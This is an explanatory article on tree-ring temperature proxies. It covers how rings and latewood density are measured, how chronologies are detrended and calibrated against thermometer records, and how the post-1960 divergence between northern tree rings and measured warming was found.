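# Proxy calibration failure and the tree-ring divergence problem

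## What is a climate proxy, and why do some trees record temperature?

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a quantity that nobody measured directly, or that nobody can. Climate scientists depend on proxies because widespread thermometer records begin only around the mid-1800s, and later in the far north. To find out whether the summers of 1100 were as warm as today's, they have to use something that formed in 1100 and still exists.

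Polar ice is one climate proxy. Water molecules that contain the heavier form of oxygen condense more readily as air cools, so less of the heavy form reaches the poles in cold periods, and the layers of an ice core preserve the difference. Corals build their skeletons in bands and take up more of the heavy oxygen in cooler water. Trees in seasonal climates add one ring of wood a year, and the ring's width and density depend partly on the weather while it grew. Björklund, von Arx and colleagues note in *Scientific Merits and Analytical Challenges of Tree‐Ring Densitometry* (2019) that tree-ring data sets outnumber every other kind of proxy record in the global databases of past climate.

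From about 1960, many tree-ring series from northern forests stopped rising with measured temperature. This well-known problem, called divergence, raises the question of whether the same trees are a reliable guide to temperatures in the centuries before thermometers. Other indirect measures can have the same problem. For instance, the number of reviewers or signatures on a decision can indicate how much people shaped it, but may stop doing so once AI does the work behind the signatures.

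### How a conifer builds a ring

Wood comes from the cambium, a thin layer of dividing cells just inside the living bark. *Biological Basis of Tree-Ring Formation* (Rathgeber, Cuny and Fonti, 2016) describes its yearly cycle. In winter the cambium is dormant and three to six cells deep. In spring, as the days lengthen and the air warms, its cells begin to divide. Each new wood cell swells to 10 to 100 times its original volume, builds a thick inner wall of cellulose, adds lignin, which makes the wood rigid and waterproof, and then dies, leaving an empty tube. In conifers, more than 90% of the wood cells are tubes called tracheids, which carry water and hold the tree up.

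Even the most productive trees add only about one cell a day to each row. Growth usually peaks around the summer solstice, at about the time the wood changes from earlywood to latewood. Earlywood forms in spring and early summer and is pale, with wide, thin-walled cells. Latewood is darker, with narrow, thick-walled cells. The line that people count on a stump is the abrupt change from one year's latewood to the next year's earlywood. The stem stops widening by autumn, but the last cells can need up to two more months to finish their walls, because lignin forms slowly in the cold.

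Temperature directly affects several of these steps, including cell division and the hardening of the cell walls. Rathgeber and colleagues also describe a newer view of tree growth, in which growth is usually limited by how fast the cambium can turn sugar into wood, not by how much sugar the leaves produce. That would help explain why a cold summer leaves a mark even on a tree with plenty of light.

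### Measuring width and density

Ring width is simple to measure. A technician smooths the surface of a wood sample and measures the distance from one ring boundary to the next, commonly to a thousandth of a millimetre.

Density takes more work to measure. Cell wall material weighs about 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre in nearly all trees, so the density of a patch of wood depends mainly on how much of it is wall rather than empty space. To measure density, laboratories cut a strip about a millimetre thick across the grain, dissolve out the resin, and X-ray the strip on film next to a stepped wedge of known density. Comparing the grey levels of the strip and the wedge converts brightness to grams per cubic centimetre. A sensor about a hundredth of a millimetre wide then moves along the image of the strip and produces a density profile that rises through each ring and drops at its edge. The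 highest point in each ring is the maximum latewood density.

Warm summers raise that peak in density. They make latewood cells larger, which alone would lower the density, but they also add more than enough wall material to make up for it. According to Björklund and colleagues, density responds to a longer part of the warm season than ring width does, and at a wider range of sites. It is also less affected by conditions in previous years, whereas rings may stay narrow for some years after a bad summer. Verschuren, Matskovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Beech latewood density as a proxy for temperature reconstruction*, call conifer latewood density the "gold standard" for year-by-year estimates of summer temperature.

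Density measurements also have weaknesses. The peak may rest on one or two cells, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, so a slightly coarse or tilted sensor blurs it and gives too low a reading, especially in narrow rings. Björklund and colleagues sent wood from the same 29 Finnish pines to 17 laboratories and found that the average level of the results differed systematically between them. Joining one laboratory's measurements of old wood to another's measurements of recent wood could therefore create a false step in the record. Some evidence also suggests that density tracks unusually warm summers less closely than unusually cold ones.

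Density is also expensive to measure. Wilson (2017), in *Blue Intensity Experiments from around the World*, notes that only a few laboratories can do it, so relatively few density records reach back more than 800 years. Blue intensity is a cheaper substitute. Lignin absorbs blue light strongly, so dense latewood looks dark in the blue part of a scanned image. Campbell, McCarroll and colleagues (2011), in *Blue Intensity In Pinus sylvestris Tree Rings*, explain how to measure blue intensity with an ordinary flatbed scanner, and report that Scots pine from northern Europe, once free of resin, yields temperature estimates equivalent to those from X-rays. However, the inner heartwood of many conifers is darker than the outer sapwood for reasons unrelated to density, which can put a false slow trend into the series. Solvents remove only part of the stain. Subtracting the earlywood's blue value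 from the latewood's helps, but does not always remove all of the bias.

### Why the treeline

A tree needs warmth, water, light and nutrients, and the scarcest of these, called the limiting factor, sets the pace of its growth. Tree rings can therefore be a good record of temperature in one forest and a useless one in another. *Beyond maximum density* (Homfeld, Reinig and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scots pine, which grows from southern Europe to beyond the Arctic Circle, is short of water in the south and short of warmth in the far north and at high elevations. For this reason, researchers studying past temperatures sample trees at the treeline, the northern or upper edge of where trees can grow, and researchers studying past droughts sample trees in dry places.

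Cold can strongly affect how trees form wood at the northern treeline. *Blue rings in trees and shrubs as indicators of early and late summer cooling events at the northern treeline* examines pines and junipers in northern Norway for rings with poorly lignified cells, which turn blue under a laboratory stain. June 1902 was exceptionally cold, and 96% of the pines formed such a ring that year.

Not all northern trees record temperature, though. *Using Blue Intensity from drought-sensitive Pinus sylvestris in Fennoscandia to improve reconstruction of past hydroclimate variability* examines Scots pines on cool but well-drained ground in Sweden. Their rings track warm-season rainfall closely enough for a reconstruction that accounts for well over half of its variation. Depending on the soil, Scots pines in Sweden can record either rainfall or temperature.

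Some trees far from the treeline also record temperature. Verschuren and colleagues measured the latewood of beeches in a lowland forest near Brussels and found a correlation of 0.73 with May to September temperature between 1833 and 2022. Ring width in the same trees showed only weak links to climate. So researchers expect the clearest temperature signal in conifers at the treeline, but other species and other measures may record temperature well elsewhere.

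Even at a good site, tree rings record temperature for only part of the year, and they contain almost no information about January. *Lack of cold temperatures is driving recent high-summer warming in the southern Rocky Mountains* reports on spruces whose latewood density follows only August daytime highs.

Insects, storms, logging, soil and shade from neighbouring trees also affect growth, so some noise always remains. Scharnweber, Heußner and colleagues (2019), in *Removing the no-analogue bias in modern accelerated tree growth leads to stronger medieval drought*, describe tree rings as "multichannel recorders" that combine many influences in one number, and report that a single climate variable rarely explains more than 50% of the variation. Homfeld and colleagues found a slightly stronger relationship using density at Torneträsk in Arctic Sweden, where the correlation with June to August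 temperature is about 0.77. Squaring this gives the share of variation the two series have in common, roughly 59%. At their wetter site in Scotland, the correlation is about 0.70 and the share is 49%.

### From core to chronology

At each of those two sites, the team took two cores from each of 50 trees. They used a hollow hand drill that removes a rod of wood 5 mm across and leaves the tree standing.

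Researchers date the rings by cross-dating, because simply counting inward from the bark is unreliable. A tree can fail to form a ring in a bad year, at least on the side where the core was taken, and every older ring would then get the wrong date. Trees in one region experience the same good and bad summers, so they share a pattern of wide and narrow rings, and a missing ring shows up where one core stops matching the others. Cross-dating also extends the record beyond the oldest living tree, by matching the outer rings of a dead trunk to the inner rings of a living one. Researchers have done this with logs from lake beds and with building timber. Scharnweber and colleagues worked with 923 series from beech planks and other old construction wood in north-eastern Germany, much of it from medieval port towns on the Baltic.

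The dated series still cannot go straight into an average, because trees age. A young tree puts its wood around a thin stem and makes wide rings, while an old one spreads its wood around a thick stem and makes narrow ones. For an invented pine, let the width expected from age alone be

width in mm = 0.40 + 1.60 × e^(−age/50).

Suppose a tree grows a 1.25 mm ring in a poor summer at age 20 and a 0.58 mm ring in a fine summer at age 150. Judged by raw width, the poor summer looks more than twice as good. The ageing curve gives expected widths of 1.47 mm at age 20 and 0.48 mm at age 150. Dividing each ring's width by its expected width gives 0.85 and 1.21, which ranks the summers correctly. Removing the ageing curve in this way is called detrending.

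Nobody knows the true ageing curve of a particular tree. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the tree's own rings, but a smooth curve will also fit a slow change in climate. If the same pine lives through 200 years of gradual warming that ends up making its rings 40% wider than age alone would, the curve 0.56 + 1.44 × e^(−age/50) fits the rings to within 3% at every age.

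| Age | Width from age alone (mm) | Width with slow warming (mm) | Fitted curve (mm) | True effect of warming | Effect left after detrending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.30 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.40 | 1.02 |

The warming has almost vanished. Single good and bad years would still show, because a smooth curve cannot follow them, but changes that take about as long as the tree's life are lost. Specialists call this the "segment-length curse".

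One way to remove the effect of a tree's age without losing slow climate changes is to build a single curve from many trees, lining up their rings by age instead of calendar year. If the trees lived in different centuries, a ring at age 50 may come from a warm period in one tree and a cold period in another, so the climate largely averages out of the curve. Dividing each tree's ring measurements by this regional curve keeps the slow changes. The method needs wood from both living and dead trees. Björklund and colleagues warn that if the trees are all living and the same age, the climate trend ends up in the curve and the division removes it.

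The last step is to average the detrended series, year by year, into a chronology for the site. Averaging works because much of the noise differs from tree to tree while the weather is common to all of them. If r is the average correlation between pairs of series and n the number of series, the common signal makes up this share of the variation in the average:

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

With r = 0.4, an ordinary value for conifer density, nine series reach the customary minimum of 0.85. The Brussels beeches agree with one another far less, with r = 0.14, and need about 35 series. This fits the results Verschuren and colleagues got when they drew smaller samples from their data, where 19 trees, most with two cores each, were enough to reach 0.85. But 0.85 is a low threshold. Those 19 trees captured only 65% of the temperature signal in the full set, and it took 55 trees to capture 90%.

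The formula also doesn't separate temperature from other influences the trees share. It measures how closely their ring patterns match, and air pollution affecting all the trees would make the patterns match as closely as a warm July would. Taking more cores doesn't remove an influence that affects every tree.

### The uniformitarian assumption

To convert a chronology to degrees, researchers fit it to thermometer readings from the years when both exist, then apply the fitted relation to the older rings. In the simplest case the relation is a straight line, T = a + b·P, where T is summer temperature, P is the value of the chronology, and a and b come from the fit. Using that line for the year 1300 assumes that a and b were the same then as in the years of the fit. This is the uniformitarian assumption, that the proxy responded to climate in the past as it does in the calibration years. It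 is named after the geologists' principle that the present is the key to the past.

If the assumption that trees respond to temperature in a constant way fails, the calculation won't reveal the error. Suppose trees in some earlier century responded half as strongly to warmth as they did in the calibration years. A summer two degrees warmer than average would be reconstructed as one degree warmer, and there are no thermometer readings from that century to correct it.

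The German beeches show that this worry is practical. Scharnweber and colleagues compared trees of the same age at different dates and found growth about 50% higher in 1950–2010 than in 1890–1950, which no climatic trend in the region could explain. They attributed the increase mainly to human influence, such as nitrogen from polluted air and changes in forest management. Average ring width was 2.00 mm in the modern wood and 1.27 mm in the medieval wood. Judged against fertilised modern trees, the medieval rings would suggest a climate drier than it really was. Detrending the two groups separately avoids that error but erases much of any real difference between the periods, so the team first estimated the extra modern growth and removed it. They could do this because the effect was visible in trees of every age. They left open whether the cold forests that supply most temperature records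 have had a similar boost, and whether latewood density would respond to it as ring width does.

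## How is a proxy calibrated against thermometer records?

To convert a chronology into temperatures with the line T = a + b·P, researchers estimate a and b by calibrating the chronology against thermometer readings. They choose which temperature the chronology should represent, fit the line over one part of the instrumental period, and test it on the rest. They then swap the two parts and repeat the fit and the test. If the line passes both tests, they refit it to the whole instrumental period and apply it to the older rings.

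The US National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) describes two assumptions behind calibration. Linearity means that the average temperature at each proxy value, plotted against that value, falls on a straight line. Stationarity, the uniformitarian assumption in statistical terms, means that the relationship between the proxy and temperature stays the same over time. Researchers can check both assumptions against thermometer records, but only for the period those records cover.

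### Choosing the temperature to fit

Researchers fit a proxy to a temperature series called the target, which covers a particular place and particular months. D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues (2007), in *On the ‘Divergence Problem’ in Northern Forests*, point out that weather stations in the far north are few, have short records, and are often some distance from the trees and at lower elevations. Many researchers therefore use an average of many stations, covering anything from one region to the whole Northern Hemisphere, instead of a single station beside the forest.

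To choose the months, researchers usually correlate the chronology with the temperature of each month and each run of consecutive months, and keep a strong match that also makes biological sense. They can use the mean temperature, the daily maximum or the daily minimum. April to September contains 21 such periods, counting single months, so the three kinds of temperature give 63 candidates. The best of the 63 correlations will usually be a little too high, because some will be high partly by luck.

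Neighbouring runs of months also tend to be warm or cold in the same years. Esper and Frank (2009), in *Divergence pitfalls in tree-ring research*, note that year-to-year agreement may therefore not separate June to August from a longer season, even where the two have warmed at different rates. Researchers can disagree in good faith about which target to use. In *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions* (Büntgen, Allen and colleagues, 2021), 15 research groups worked from the same nine sets of ring widths, and no two chose the same target.

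Calibration choices can change the size of reconstructed temperature swings by several tenths of a degree. In *Effect of scaling and regression on reconstructed temperature amplitude*, Esper, Frank and colleagues (2005) calibrated four published reconstructions of Northern Hemisphere temperature over the past thousand years against eight versions of the thermometer record. The versions covered the whole hemisphere or only the part north of 20°N, land alone or land and sea, and the full year or only April to September. In one reconstruction, the difference between the coldest and warmest decades ranged from 0.93 °C to 1.31 °C depending on the version used. In another, changing the calibration years from 1856–1980 to 1900–1977 increased that difference by 49%, or 0.35 °C. Across all the reasonable options, including the method of fitting, the results could differ by about 0.5 °C, roughly the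 whole range of temperature over the millennium in the latest assessment at the time by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### Regression and scaling

The two common ways to fit the line use the same five numbers from the calibration years: the mean T̄ and standard deviation s_T of the measured temperature, the mean P̄ and standard deviation s_P of the chronology, and the correlation r between the two. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a series' values from their mean.

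Linear regression finds the line that makes the squared differences between measured and estimated temperature as small as possible on average. Writing T̂ for the estimated temperature, that line is

T̂ = T̄ + r · (s_T / s_P) · (P − P̄).

Scaling gives the chronology the same mean and the same standard deviation as the measured temperature. To do this, researchers subtract the chronology's own mean, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by the temperature's standard deviation and add the temperature's mean:

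T̂ = T̄ + (s_T / s_P) · (P − P̄).

Regression and scaling differ only by the factor r. Suppose summers average 10.0 °C with a standard deviation of 1.2 °C, the chronology averages 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and r is 0.7. A ring index of 1.30 then gives 11.7 °C by regression and 12.4 °C by scaling.

Regression gives the smaller departure from the mean because soil, insects and shade also affect the ring. Summers of quite different temperatures can produce an index of 1.30, and the best single estimate for them is their average, which is closer to 10.0 °C than the index alone would suggest. If r were zero, the index would carry no information about temperature, and the best estimate for every year would be the mean. The National Research Council's report defends the regression estimate on these grounds, since any line that moves the estimates further from the mean will be less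 accurate in the calibration years.

However, the temperatures estimated by regression vary too little. Their standard deviation is r times that of the measured temperatures, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the swings. Esper and colleagues scaled one of the four reconstructions and found a difference of 0.62 °C between the 1690s and the 1930s. Its correlation with the thermometer records was 0.55, so regression gave 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34 °C. Across the four reconstructions and all the targets, regression gave differences 17% to 67% smaller than scaling did. A graph that joins a regressed reconstruction to thermometer readings can mislead, because it shows the full swings of the present but reduced swings for the past.

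The National Research Council's report describes a test of this effect using temperatures from a climate model, where every value is known. Researchers added random noise to some of these temperatures to imitate proxies, then used the imitations to reconstruct the temperature of the Northern Hemisphere. The reconstruction varied less than the model's true temperatures, and adding more noise reduced its variation further.

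Scaling restores the swings but makes the errors larger. McCarroll, Young and Loader (2015), in *Measuring the skill of variance-scaled climate reconstructions*, worked out by how much. The starting point is the error from estimating the mean temperature for every year, which averages s_T² when squared. Regression reduces this to (1 − r²) · s_T², while scaling gives 2(1 − r) · s_T². The share of the original error that each method removes is therefore

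regression: r²
scaling: 2r − 1.

When a proxy's correlation with temperature is 0.9, regression explains 0.81 of the temperature variance and scaling explains 0.80, so scaling loses almost no accuracy. At a correlation of 0.6, the shares are 0.36 and 0.20. Below 0.5, the share for scaling is negative, so the mean temperature would have been a better estimate. McCarroll and colleagues advise against scaling below 0.5, and three of the 17 published reconstructions they list fall below it.

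They also give an example where scaling works well. The ice on the Tornio River, on the border between Sweden and Finland, breaks up earlier after a warm spring, and the date has a correlation of −0.82 with April and May temperature. Measured spring temperatures ranged over 9.3 °C in 150 years. Regression on the break-up dates gave a range of 7.4 °C and scaling gave 9.1 °C. Scaling removed almost as much of the error as regression, 64% compared with 67%.

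A reconstruction can match the range of measured temperatures and still put the wrong years at the extremes. McCarroll and colleagues tested this on a pine record from northern Fennoscandia that has an unusually high correlation of 0.81 with summer temperature. Of the roughly 12 summers in the warmest tenth of the 116 calibration years, regression placed only two above the threshold for that group and scaling placed three, which chance alone could produce. Regression correctly placed six of the coldest tenth. So the high correlation comes largely from cold summers, and the record is a much weaker guide to warm ones. McCarroll and colleagues warn that reconstructions of past warm periods would therefore be too cool.

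### What the fit does to lasting warmth

The loss is larger when the climate moves away from the calibration mean and stays there. Suppose the tree's response to temperature never changes and the noise in its rings is unrelated to temperature. If summers become permanently 1.0 °C warmer, the index rises on average by r · (s_P / s_T). Regression multiplies this rise by r · (s_T / s_P), so the reconstruction shows only r² °C of warming on average. Scaling multiplies it by s_T / s_P, so the reconstruction shows r °C.

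Researchers can also fit the index to the temperature, instead of the temperature to the index, and then invert the equation. This recovers a lasting change in full but magnifies the noise. The table compares the three methods for a correlation of 0.70, which Homfeld and colleagues found at their Scottish site.

| Method | Spread of the estimates (measured temperature = 1) | Average estimate for a lasting +1.0 °C | Share of error removed in the calibration years |
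|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.70 | +0.49 °C | 0.49 |
| Scaling | 1.00 | +0.70 °C | 0.40 |
| Index fitted to temperature, then reversed | 1.43 | +1.00 °C | −0.04 |

Regression removes about half of the warming even though the trees respond as they always did, so the method itself can cause some of the gap between trees and thermometers. Esper and Frank warn that the risk is greatest when researchers combine regression with a calibration that covers only the early, cooler years, because the warm years then lie furthest from the calibration mean. They recommend scaling to reduce the problem.

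The table assumes that the trees follow slow temperature changes no better than fast ones, which is often too pessimistic. In three of the four hemispheric reconstructions, Esper and colleagues found correlations with the thermometer records above 0.8 for variations slower than about 20 years and below 0.3 for faster ones. Smoothing both series before the fit therefore preserves more of the temperature swings. But a 125-year record smoothed over 20 years contains only about a dozen independent values, and a line can fit that few values well by chance.

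### Testing the line on years left out

A line will always fit the years that produced it fairly well. Verification therefore uses years that played no part in the fit, and researchers commonly report two scores for it. Both compare the errors of the reconstruction with the errors of a flat line, which is the same temperature for every year. The reduction of error, or RE, uses the mean of the calibration years, T̄c, as the flat line:

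RE = 1 − Σ(T − T̂)² / Σ(T − T̄c)².

The coefficient of efficiency, or CE, uses the mean of the verification years, T̄v:

CE = 1 − Σ(T − T̂)² / Σ(T − T̄v)².

In both formulas the sums run over the verification years. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the flat line, and a negative score means it is worse. CE is the harder test and is never higher than RE, because no flat line fits the verification years better than their own mean.

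An example with five invented summers shows what the scores can detect. The calibration years average 10.0 °C and the verification years average 11.0 °C. One reconstruction gets the verification average right but misses every difference between years. The other follows every rise and fall exactly but is always 0.6 °C too cool.

| | Measured (°C) | Right average, no pattern (°C) | Right pattern, too cool (°C) |
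|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| Summer 2 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| Summer 3 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Summer 4 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Summer 5 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| RE | | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| CE | | 0.00 | −3.50 |

RE is high for both reconstructions because both show the summers becoming warmer. It can show whether a reconstruction follows a change in the average between the two periods, but it can hide poor performance within the verification years. The National Research Council's report explains that if the trees and the thermometers share a rising trend, that trend alone can produce a high RE even when the trees do not track shorter-term changes.

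CE exposes both faults. Ordinary correlation would miss the second, because the reconstruction that is always 0.6 °C too cool correlates perfectly with the measurements. The National Research Council's report gives a more extreme hypothetical example, with a squared correlation of 1 and a CE of −18.9. Correlation measures how well the predictions would match the measurements after being shifted and rescaled to fit them.

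After the first test, researchers usually swap the two periods, fitting to the later years and testing on the earlier ones. McCarroll and colleagues explain that if both scores are positive in both directions, researchers conventionally treat the relation as stable and refit the line to the whole period. For example, the average of the 15 groups' reconstructions passed when the period was split into 1794–1905 and 1906–2015.

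Problems in the thermometer record can also cause a failed test. According to Esper and colleagues, land and sea measurements covered less than 20% of the Northern Hemisphere in the 1860s, about half in the 1900s and about 90% in the 1950s. When a line fitted to recent years fails on early ones, the tree-ring estimates may be right and the early readings wrong. Bradley (1999), in *Dendroclimatology*, recommends re-examining the tree-ring data, the model and the test data before deciding which is at fault.

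Verification periods are also short, and because neighbouring years resemble each other, two adjoining periods are not fully independent tests. The National Research Council calculated that the 45 years of verification data for one well-known reconstruction contained only about nine independent pieces of information about variations of a decade or longer. That is too few to measure how well a reconstruction tracks slow changes, which are what people most want to know about the Middle Ages.

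### Moving-window correlations

Splitting the record in two can reveal that the relation changed, but not when. To find the timing, researchers calculate the correlation in a window of fixed length, move the window forward by a year and calculate it again. With a 31-year window, the value for year t is

r(t) = correlation of T and P over the years t − 15 to t + 15.

D'Arrigo and colleagues compared a combined ring-width record from Alaska with the region's June and July temperatures. The correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6 in the early twentieth century and later fell to almost zero. To check whether the weakening was due only to the two series' different trends, they also compared changes from one year to the next. The correlation between those changes fell from 0.62 in 1910–1969 to 0.31 in 1970–2002, so year-to-year agreement had weakened too.

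The method is useful where thermometer records are long. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe work on spruces in the Swiss Alps, where temperature records go back to 1760. Correlations in moving 51-year windows showed that the trees' response to temperature and rainfall was unstable, and the researchers decided against using them to reconstruct temperature.

Moving correlations also vary by chance. Even if the true correlation stayed at 0.5, about one separate 31-year window in 20 would give a value below 0.18 or above 0.73. Successive windows share 30 of their 31 years, so a single run of unusual summers can produce a smooth, convincing dip that lasts for decades. In a record that ends in 2002, the last complete window is centred on 1987, so a change in the final years appears only faintly.

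A moving correlation cannot detect a constant error. Adding 0.6 °C to every estimate, or doubling every departure from the mean, leaves the correlation unchanged. In the table of five summers, the reconstruction that is always too cool would have a correlation of 1 in every window. This matters for divergence because, as Esper and Frank point out, trees can keep following year-to-year changes while failing to register all of the long-term warming. Researchers need a moving correlation to detect a loss of year-to-year agreement, and they need RE and CE, or a plot of the differences between the two series, to detect a gap in level.

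### What a good score leaves open

Reconstructions can pass these tests and still disagree about past temperatures. Bradley describes two reconstructions of summer temperature in northern Fennoscandia that used the same tree-ring data but different calibration years. One accounted for 69% of the variation in measured temperature during its calibration period and the other for 56%, and each gave statistically significant results when tested on the other's calibration years. But they differed in important ways in earlier centuries, both in some individual years and in slower temperature changes. Bradley treats this as a warning against reading much into individual years.

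Bradley compares two reconstructions of May to August temperature in the northern Ural Mountains over about a thousand years. One used ring widths and removed the effect of each tree's ageing with a flexible smooth curve. The other used latewood density and removed the effect of ageing with a single regional curve. The two reconstructions are similar in the calibration and verification years but very different before them, because the flexible curves also removed slow changes in climate. The tests did not detect this loss because a few decades of thermometer readings are too short to show it.

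Verification is also done on the part of the record that is easiest to reconstruct. Recent centuries usually have the most trees, and the ageing curves of old living trees are nearly flat there, so detrending errors do little harm. Bradley notes that errors are most likely in the earliest part, where there are few trees and no thermometer records to check the reconstruction against.

Another difficulty is that the distant past may have been warmer or colder than any of the calibration years. Statisticians do widen the margin of error for values far from the calibration mean. For a single year, the expected squared error of a regression estimate is

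s² · [1 + 1/n + (P − P̄)² / Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)²],

where s² is the average squared scatter around the fitted line, n is the number of calibration years, and the sum runs over those years. The last term grows as P moves away from the calibration mean. But with 100 calibration years and an index three standard deviations from the mean, the bracket comes to about 1.10 and the margin of error widens by only 5%. This small allowance covers the possibility that chance tilted the line. It does not cover the possibility that the line bends beyond the calibration years or was a different line in another century. The National Research Council's report accordingly holds that a reconstruction outside the calibrated range needs a scientific reason for expecting the relation to hold there, in addition to the statistics.

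### A broken calibration, worked through

An invented tree without any noise makes the consequences easy to follow. Temperatures are differences from the average summer of the early calibration years, and the index is 1.00 in such a summer. Before 1960 the index rises by 0.10 for each degree, so the temperature is

T = (index − 1.00) / 0.10.

Later, summers warm to +1.0 °C. The index should be 1.10, but some other factor, such as drought or pollution, holds it at 1.04. The pre-1960 calibration line converts 1.04 to +0.4 °C, so recent warmth looks 0.6 °C smaller than it was. The reconstruction with the right pattern in the table of five summers has the same error, and its RE was still fairly high at 0.67.

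A researcher who did not know about the other factor might instead include the recent years in the calibration. A line through the two points (0 °C, 1.00) and (+1.0 °C, 1.04) has a slope of 0.04 per degree. It fits both points exactly, so nothing in the fit looks wrong. Suppose that wood from a medieval summer has an index of 1.05, and that the tree was then responding as it did before 1960. The true temperature was +0.5 °C, but the new line gives 0.05 / 0.04 = +1.25 °C. Because the line's slope reflects the weakened response, it exaggerates how far past summers departed from the average, making warm summers too warm and cold summers too cold by the same factor.

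Real calibrations usually include unaffected and affected years, so both errors appear together. The last row of the table shows the result of an ordinary regression of temperature on the index for four summers. Three are from before 1960, at −0.5, 0 and +0.5 °C, with indices of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05. The fourth is the recent summer at +1.0 °C, with an index of 1.04.

| Years in the fit | Estimate for the recent summer (true value +1.0 °C) | Estimate for the medieval summer (true value +0.5 °C) |
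|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 only | +0.4 °C | +0.5 °C |
| An average early summer and the recent summer | +1.0 °C | +1.25 °C |
| Three early summers and the recent summer | +0.64 °C | +0.77 °C |

In every row, the medieval summer is estimated to be warmer than the recent one, although it was half a degree cooler. Changing the calibration years cannot correct this, because the medieval index (1.05) is higher than the recent index (1.04), and any line that rises with temperature will keep them in that order. The order is correct only when the researcher compares the medieval estimate from the first row with the thermometer reading for the recent summer.

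Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues described the divergence across hundreds of northern sites in *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes* (1998). They warned of the second error, that researchers who ignored the divergence could overestimate past temperatures. D'Arrigo and colleagues add that the same bias makes recent warming look smaller in comparison. Many researchers have therefore left recent decades out of their calibrations, as in the first row of the table.

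Leaving those years out shortens the overlap with the thermometer records, so there is less data for fitting and testing the calibration. It also removes the warmest summers, which would be the best evidence of how trees respond to warmth. In the invented example, the line from before 1960 gives the right answer for the medieval summer only because the other factor was absent in the Middle Ages. A factor that sets in whenever summers become warm, such as drought, could have held down the medieval index as well, and the true temperature could have been well above +0.5 °C. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the calibration alone, so they have to find out what weakened the trees' response. Kunz (2026) attributes the lack of an answer partly to a shortage of density records that reach into the twenty-first century on both sides of the Atlantic.

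## What changed in the tree-ring records after about 1960?

The first report that northern trees were losing their temperature signal came from Alaska in 1995. Ring widths there had stopped matching thermometer readings from one summer to the next. Three years later, another team found a gap between tree rings and thermometer readings across the northern forests. The rings in this wider network still differed between warm and cold summers, but much of the long-term warming did not show up in them.

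### Alaska, 1995

Cold should limit the growth of white spruce at the Alaskan treeline. Jacoby and D'Arrigo (1995), in *Tree ring width and density evidence of climatic and potential forest change*, measured ring width and maximum latewood density in the same trees and got two different temperature histories. They took width to reflect annual temperature and density to reflect summer temperature. The widths indicated a warming that peaked in the 1940s and left temperatures close to their highest level in three centuries. The densities indicated that recent summers were warm, but no warmer than some earlier periods. Jacoby and D'Arrigo (1997), in *Tree rings, carbon dioxide, and climatic change*, estimated that annual temperature had risen 2 to 3 °C over the past century and summer temperature 0.5 to 1 °C.

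The weakening signal was a side result of the 1995 paper, whose abstract mentions it only in the last sentence, which suggests that higher temperatures and drier years "may be changing the tree response to climate". According to D'Arrigo and colleagues, who credit this study with first noting the problem, both ring width and density had become weaker guides to temperature in recent decades. Their correlation with local rainfall had risen, and the link between growth and rainfall first became statistically significant after the 1960s. Jacoby and D'Arrigo suspected that warming had left the trees short of water, one of several causes that researchers have since proposed.

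D'Arrigo and colleagues found the same pattern in an Alaska-wide comparison using ring widths from five regions. Year-to-year agreement with June and July temperature halved after 1969, while the correlation with July and August rainfall rose from slightly negative early in the century to between 0.3 and 0.4 late in the century.

The halving of the correlation is uncertain because the later period has only 33 years. The correlation was 0.62 in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.76, and 0.31 in the later period, with an interval of about −0.04 to 0.59. A standard test gives roughly a 7% chance of a difference this large if the true correlation had never changed, so the Alaskan figures alone are only suggestive. The rise in the rainfall correlation strengthens the case for a real change, as do similar losses at other Alaskan sites, although some of those studies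 share data.

### The northern network, 1998

Keith Briffa's group at the University of East Anglia and Fritz Schweingruber's laboratory in Switzerland had spent years building a network of tree-ring density measurements, which by 1998 covered more than 300 cool, moist sites around the Northern Hemisphere. In *Trees tell of past climates* (1998), Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues averaged all the sites into one series and compared it with the mean April to September temperature of the same regions.

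They then looked at fast and slow variations separately. When they removed variations slower than about ten years from both series, leaving only the differences between neighbouring summers, the correlation was about 0.7 for 1881–1981, with no sign of weakening. When they instead smoothed both series to keep only changes over a decade or more, the correlation was 0.89 for 1881–1960 but 0.64 for 1881–1981. Squaring these correlations gives the share of slow variation common to trees and thermometers, which was about 79% for the shorter period and 41% for the longer one.

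Adding only 21 years caused this fall. A series smoothed over ten years has about eight independent values between 1881 and 1960 and about ten between 1881 and 1981. Two more values could have such a large effect only if ring density and temperature differed widely in both decades, and they did, because summers warmed while density declined. With so few independent values, the figure of 0.64 is rough, but two other results support it. Ring widths from the same network also diverged from temperature after about 1950 or 1960, and the gap also appeared when the team looked at separate parts of the continents instead of the whole hemisphere.

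The same team also checked how much wood the trees were adding, using the area of each year's ring instead of its width. They compared trees of similar age to keep ageing from distorting the result. In white spruces from northern North America and larches from north-eastern Siberia, growth rose almost steadily between about 1850 and 1940 and then levelled off. Density in the same two groups had no long-term trend before it began to decline in the 1950s or 1960s. Divergence therefore doesn't have to mean that trees were growing badly by historical standards, because in these two groups growth stopped rising while the temperature went on rising.

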